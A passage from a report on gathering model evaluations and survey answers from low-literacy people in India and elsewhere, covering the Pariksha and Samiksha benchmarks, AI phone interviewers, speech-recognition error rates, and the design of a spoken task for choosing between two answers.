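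Watts and colleagues also repeated a tenth of the comparisons with the answers in reverse order, and the verdict stayed the same more than 90 per cent of the time. That suggests most workers weren't choosing by position. But if each verdict was the majority vote of three workers, as elsewhere in the study, one careless worker could easily have gone unnoticed.

On their project page, Watts and colleagues say the workers "represent the average Indian". Nobody can check this, because the study recorded only that the workers were native speakers. They gave their reasons aloud but read the answers on a screen, so the task still excluded people who can't read.

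### Samiksha

Pariksha's researchers and Karya chose the questions themselves. Samiksha, a later project by Karya, Microsoft Research India and the Collective Intelligence Project, starts with civil society organisations. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Jhilmil* explains that these organisations often know both the subject and the community.

In *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up*, Hamna, Bhat and colleagues (2025) describe a health pilot that ran from June to August 2025. It had four stages:

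1. Researchers interviewed representatives of five organisations, four of which already ran chatbots, about what people ask and what makes a good answer. They turned the suggestions into eight topics, such as maternal health and care of the elderly.
2. Fifteen Karya workers, five each for Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam, wrote 810 questions they might ask a doctor, nurse or pharmacist. They also adapted 780 questions, drawn from the organisations' chatbot records, into their languages.
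3. Researchers condensed the organisations' advice into four criteria, which covered clarity, helpfulness, apparent accuracy, and whether an answer was complete without rambling.
4. Three models answered about half the questions. Twenty-three workers, 12 of whom had also written questions, rated each answer on the four criteria and compared the answers in pairs, with a spoken explanation each time. GPT-4o and Sarvam-M judged them too.

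The questions improve on translated tests. One woman wrote that older women at home told her to breastfeed immediately after birth, but the hospital's doctors prevented it. But the researchers' examples influenced what the workers asked. A sample question about snake bites led several of them to ask about rat bites.

Both the workers and the automated judges ranked Llama-3.1 last. The workers preferred Qwen3 overall, while GPT-4o preferred Sarvam-M. The automated judges gave nearly everything high marks, and their scores for individual answers correlated at only about 0.13 with the workers' scores, compared with 0.40 between the two judges.

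Hamna and colleagues conclude that automated judges can't replace people here. The low correlation is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because it also depends on how consistently the workers scored, which Hamna and colleagues didn't report for the pilot. If the correlation between two workers' scores for the same answers was 0.25, even a perfect judge's scores could correlate with one worker's at only about 0.5. The workers noticed missing information and subtle factual errors that the automated judges overlooked, which supports the conclusion more directly.

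Samiksha has since grown. The Collective Intelligence Project's *The Road to the India AI Impact Summit* reports more than 25,000 questions in 11 languages and six subject areas, with over 100,000 human evaluations. Karya reports more than 20,000 questions in four subject areas, so the partners may be counting different stages of the work.

### From good answers to preferred values

In both projects, workers mainly judge whether an answer is good. Nearly everyone would count clear Kannada and correct advice on dengue as good, so disagreement between workers is largely error. When answers differ in the values they express, disagreement is part of what a project is meant to measure.

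Majority votes would then distort the result. Suppose 70 per cent of people think the widowed mother should move in with her daughter, and three people chosen at random judge each comparison. The majority will favour the duty answer 78 per cent of the time. A reward model trained on these majority votes would score that answer 1.29 points ahead, instead of the 0.85 points that match the 70 per cent support. Keeping every individual choice avoids this.

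Samiksha's last stage would also have to change if the method were used to measure values. In the larger project, subject experts check a sample of the workers' evaluations. A doctor can correct a worker who approves of a dangerous dose, but has no such authority to correct a worker's view on whether a daughter is obliged to house her mother.

The organisations' role also needs more care. One organisation told Hamna and colleagues that if a woman's family opposes her taking a training course, a chatbot shouldn't just tell her that she is free to ignore them. Many women may agree with the organisation, but some may want to hear that they are free to ignore their families. Several organisations said they couldn't speak for users. They are well placed to suggest dilemmas and natural wording, and people selected at random from the community can then choose between the answers.

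Who those people are also matters more. Fourteen of the 15 workers who wrote the pilot's questions had been to college. A graduate can spot bad grammar on behalf of her neighbours, but she may not share their values. In the South African portrait survey, people with more schooling supported conformity and tradition less. The candidate answers would also need to differ in values, and taking them from different models may not ensure this because models tend to lean the same way.

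### Interviews by conversational AI

A conversational AI interviewer turns speech into text, uses a language model to interpret it, and speaks the next question. Unlike a recorded-voice survey, it can rephrase a question or ask what someone meant.

*Improving Survey Participation in Low-Literacy Populations Through Value-Sensitive Conversational AI* compared six ways of questioning 315 married women in rural Uttar Pradesh and Bihar in late 2025. None had an undergraduate degree, and 38 per cent had no schooling. The ten questions started with age and education, then covered going out alone, spending money, menstruation and contraception.

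| Mode | Women | Average share of questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| Paper form, read aloud by a local volunteer | 60 | 46% |
| Web form with optional audio | 60 | 51% |
| Voice on a web page, answers tapped | 45 | 68% |
| Phone call with a neutral AI voice | 60 | 74% |
| The same, with a respectful, slower, reassuring agent | 45 | 83% |
| The same, with local dialect and sounds such as "hmm" | 45 | 89% |

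Community health workers helped choose the voices and forms of address for the adapted versions. The gap between the last two modes could be due to chance.

The larger differences are hard to interpret because the trial did not assign women to modes at random. Each of 21 volunteers used a single mode with 15 women, and the modes were allocated to volunteers for practical convenience, so each row in the table depends on three or four volunteers. If those with the paper forms were less patient, or knew the women too well for questions about contraception, paper would look worse than it is. The trial found no significant differences between volunteers using the same mode, but with so few volunteers it could easily have missed them.

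The percentages are also the average share of questions each woman answered, not the share of women who finished. Across all modes, only 27 per cent of the women answered the final question, which asked who decides whether they will have another child.

The trial also didn't check whether the answers were accurate, and a completed question could have a wrong answer. In the phone modes, a small language model decided whether a spoken reply matched one of the options. If it recorded "no" as "yes", the question still counted as answered. A polite, encouraging voice could also lead a woman to say something just to be agreeable.

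Other pilots show how much participation varies. *What We Learned*, by the Indian consultancy Sattva, describes its AI phone surveys. Of 100 scholarship students who knew the call was coming, 51 completed the survey, compared with 13 of 100 former apprentices whose programme had ended six months earlier. In a larger project, Sattva called 6,000 people from a skills programme. About 4,000 picked up, and 806 finished the survey.

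Sattva's early agent treated a pause of a couple of seconds as the end of an answer and interrupted with "understood". Someone deciding between two pieces of family advice would probably pause often, and such an agent could cut them off. In a later call, a student explained that he had paid for his education with savings and by selling family land, but the agent recorded only the land.

In Peru, the research firm 60 Decibels tested an AI interviewer on university students, who are not a low-literacy group. Its *From Weeks to Days* reports a much lower response rate than human callers get, and shorter answers to open questions. Gallup has tested AI interviewing on a larger scale, with more than half a million call attempts in seven languages on four continents. Marlar and Leon, in *Gallup Launches Research on AI Phone Interviewing*, leave open who agrees to take part and whether people answer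 an AI as they would a person or a form.

A planned trial in Kenya could answer some of this. Koca's *Validating AI Voice Agent Methodologies for Behavioral Data Collection in Kenya* describes a design that would randomly assign 800 people to a human or an AI caller. The trial would repeat some questions to test consistency, measure the tendency to give socially approved answers, and have outside reviewers rate transcripts without knowing whether a human or an AI conducted the interview. Its topic is confidence in vaccines, so family values would still need a similar trial.

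### What speech recognition gets wrong

Speech-recognition researchers usually report a word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words the speaker said. The rate can exceed 100 per cent because software can add words.

Speech recognition error rates vary widely by language and accent. *AfriVox-v2* (2026) reports that systems with error rates below 5 per cent on standard English tests have rates five to ten times higher with African accents. In some African languages that the systems officially support, rates exceed 100 per cent. *Where Are We At with Automatic Speech Recognition for the Bambara Language?* (2026) reports error rates between 107 and 123 per cent for OpenAI's Whisper models in Bambara, a major language of Mali. Two of Meta's systems did much better after training on even a little Bambara, so collecting a modest set of local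 recordings may be worthwhile.

Error rates are similarly uneven within India. *Benchmarking Automatic Speech Recognition for Indian Languages in Agricultural Contexts* (Chandrashekar, Singh and Pedapudi, 2026) reports 16 per cent for Hindi recordings about farming and, at best, 35 per cent for Odia. *Voice of India* (2026) found district rates from about 4 to 44 per cent. Rates were below 10 per cent across much of the Hindi-speaking north but higher in north Bihar, where many people speak Maithili or Bhojpuri. Two of the four districts in the trial with 315 women are in north Bihar.

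Word error rates can also be misleading. Dalmia, Midha and Doshi (2026), in *FormBharo*, tested five speech recognition systems on Hindi speech and found word error rates between 83 and 101 per cent. After a language model set aside harmless differences, such as alternative spellings of the same word, the rates fell to between 5.5 and 12.7 per cent. The system with the lowest unadjusted rate had the second-highest adjusted rate.

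FormBharo is a voice agent that fills in forms by phone. The Indian nonprofit ARMMAN is piloting it to enrol low-income mothers in a health programme. Dalmia and colleagues tested its parts on 960 simulated calls, assembled from recordings of five women. Claude Sonnet 4.6 filled in 99.7 per cent of the form's fields correctly when given perfect transcripts, but between 85 and 93 per cent when the transcripts came from speech recognition software, depending on the software. The accuracy of another model, GLM-5.1, fell by 41 percentage points with one of the recognition systems. The form included names and phone numbers, which are much harder to recognise than a choice between "first" and "second".

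Speech recognition errors can bias results even when people choose between only two words. Suppose software records "first" as "second" one time in ten, but the reverse only one time in fifty. If the duty answer always comes first and 70 per cent of people prefer it, the recorded share will be 64 per cent. Randomising the order raises this to 68 per cent, because the errors then affect both answers equally. Having people press a key instead of speaking avoids the problem.

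Spoken reasons are more vulnerable to transcription errors because software has to transcribe whole sentences. Wollburg (2026), in *Enhancing Living Standards Surveys in LMICs using Large Language Models*, warns that the errors may be systematic. If software transcribes city Hindi well and Maithili badly, an analyst who reads only the intelligible transcripts will learn mainly why city people made their choices. Wollburg's World Bank programme plans to test transcription of recorded interviews in Bangladesh, Nepal, Kenya and Malawi. In Bangladesh, it will compare some answers with things an interviewer can see, such as the respondent's housing.

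### A spoken choice between two answers

No project described here has asked people who can't read to compare two model answers. Suppose a developer wants to put the widow's case to them, with two written answers of 150 words each. At 150 words a minute, the spoken task might look like this:

| Step | Seconds | What projects have tested |
|---|---|---|
| Hear the daughter's question (50 words) | 20 | Surveys routinely read questions aloud |
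| Hear the two answers, in random order | 120 | Pariksha reversed the order, but on a screen |
| Hear a one-sentence reminder of each | 15 | Apparently nothing |
| Choose by key or voice, then confirm | 15 | AI phone surveys query unclear replies, but the trial with 315 women didn't measure accuracy |
| Give a reason aloud | 30 | Pariksha and Samiksha, with people who could read |
| Answer a comprehension question | 10 | Audio interviews in Malawi and Liberia, with simple factual questions |

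One comparison takes three and a half minutes, so a 20-minute session has room for five. Pariksha's workers took longer, about five minutes per item, but they read longer answers.

The main difficulty in comparing two spoken answers is remembering them. When the second answer ends, about two minutes have passed since the listener heard the start of the first, so she should be able to replay either one. A reminder such as "The first says your mother should move in; the second says to decide with your husband" would help, but she may then judge the reminder instead of the answer. Leaving the reminder out for a random half of listeners would show whether it changes their choices.

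Shorter answers would help more. The developer can have a model write 60-word answers meant for listening instead of shortening written ones. Each pair then takes 48 seconds to play, so a session has room for eight comparisons. People would also be judging the exact words a voice assistant might say to them, so the developer wouldn't have to assume that a summary represents the original. But their choices might not apply to long written answers.

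The same native speaker should record both answers, because a listener may otherwise choose the voice that sounds kinder. Software can randomize the order of the answers for each person and repeat one pair in reverse order near the end of the session.

Asking respondents for a reason helps reveal misunderstandings. If a woman picks the duty answer and explains that a husband should have the last word in his own home, she has probably mixed up the two answers. Where transcription is poor, someone who speaks the respondents' language should listen to a sample of the reasons. Reading each choice back to the respondent also catches slips, but someone who says yes to everything will confirm a wrong entry.

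For the comprehension check, the recording could ask in which answer the mother moves in. As with repeated comparisons, the share of people guessing is about twice the share who get it wrong. Those who fail should hear the pair again, because dropping them would exclude the people the project is meant to reach.

Before using the spoken task with people who can't read, a developer can randomly assign 300 good readers to read the answers and 300 to hear them. A gap of more than about seven percentage points between the groups' choices would suggest that listening itself changes the choice. People who can't read may still find the spoken task easier or harder than good readers do.

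### Access, pay, consent and privacy

Karya's app requires a smartphone, which most South Asian adults lack. A spoken task could run on a basic phone, but many women in the region don't have even that. Most of Karya's workers are women, which shows that many women can do such work from home, but doesn't show that women whose families restrict phone use can do it. An interviewer who brings a phone and earphones could reach some of these women, but this would require a household visit. People who are hard of hearing would still need another way to take part.

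Pariksha paid 10 rupees per item, which comes to 120 rupees (about $1.40) an hour at five minutes per item. Karya's rates are well above India's minimum wage, but Community Alignment's annotators earned at least $28 an hour for similar work. By the end of 2025, Karya had paid its workers $3.2 million, an average of about $24 per person, so for most this is occasional income. The organisations that advised Samiksha's pilot received nothing, though Hamna and colleagues plan to pay them in future. Money sent by mobile phone may also never reach a woman if the SIM card is in her husband's name.

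No ethics board had approved the trial with 315 women. The women gave spoken consent but were not told that they were talking to an AI. The stated reason for not telling them was that explaining AI to people with little experience of it might have required training. But someone can understand "this is a computer, not a person" without learning how it works. A follow-up will compare women who know they are talking to an AI with women who don't, which should show whether disclosure changes participation.

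Marlar and Leon note that in the United States it may be illegal for an AI interviewer to obtain consent itself, in which case a person would have to start the call. *Responsible AI Integration In Survey Research* (2026), from the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), proposes a framework for disclosing how a survey used AI.

Relatives and neighbours may recognise a speaker in a voice recording, a risk that ticks on a form don't carry. Sayouti lists consent, secure storage and confidentiality among the challenges of recording household interviews. People nearby can also overhear spoken reasons. A woman can press 2 without her mother-in-law knowing what she chose, but her mother-in-law may hear her explain why a wife needn't obey her husband. The spoken reason should therefore be optional, and the project should record how often women skip it and whether anyone else was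 in the room.
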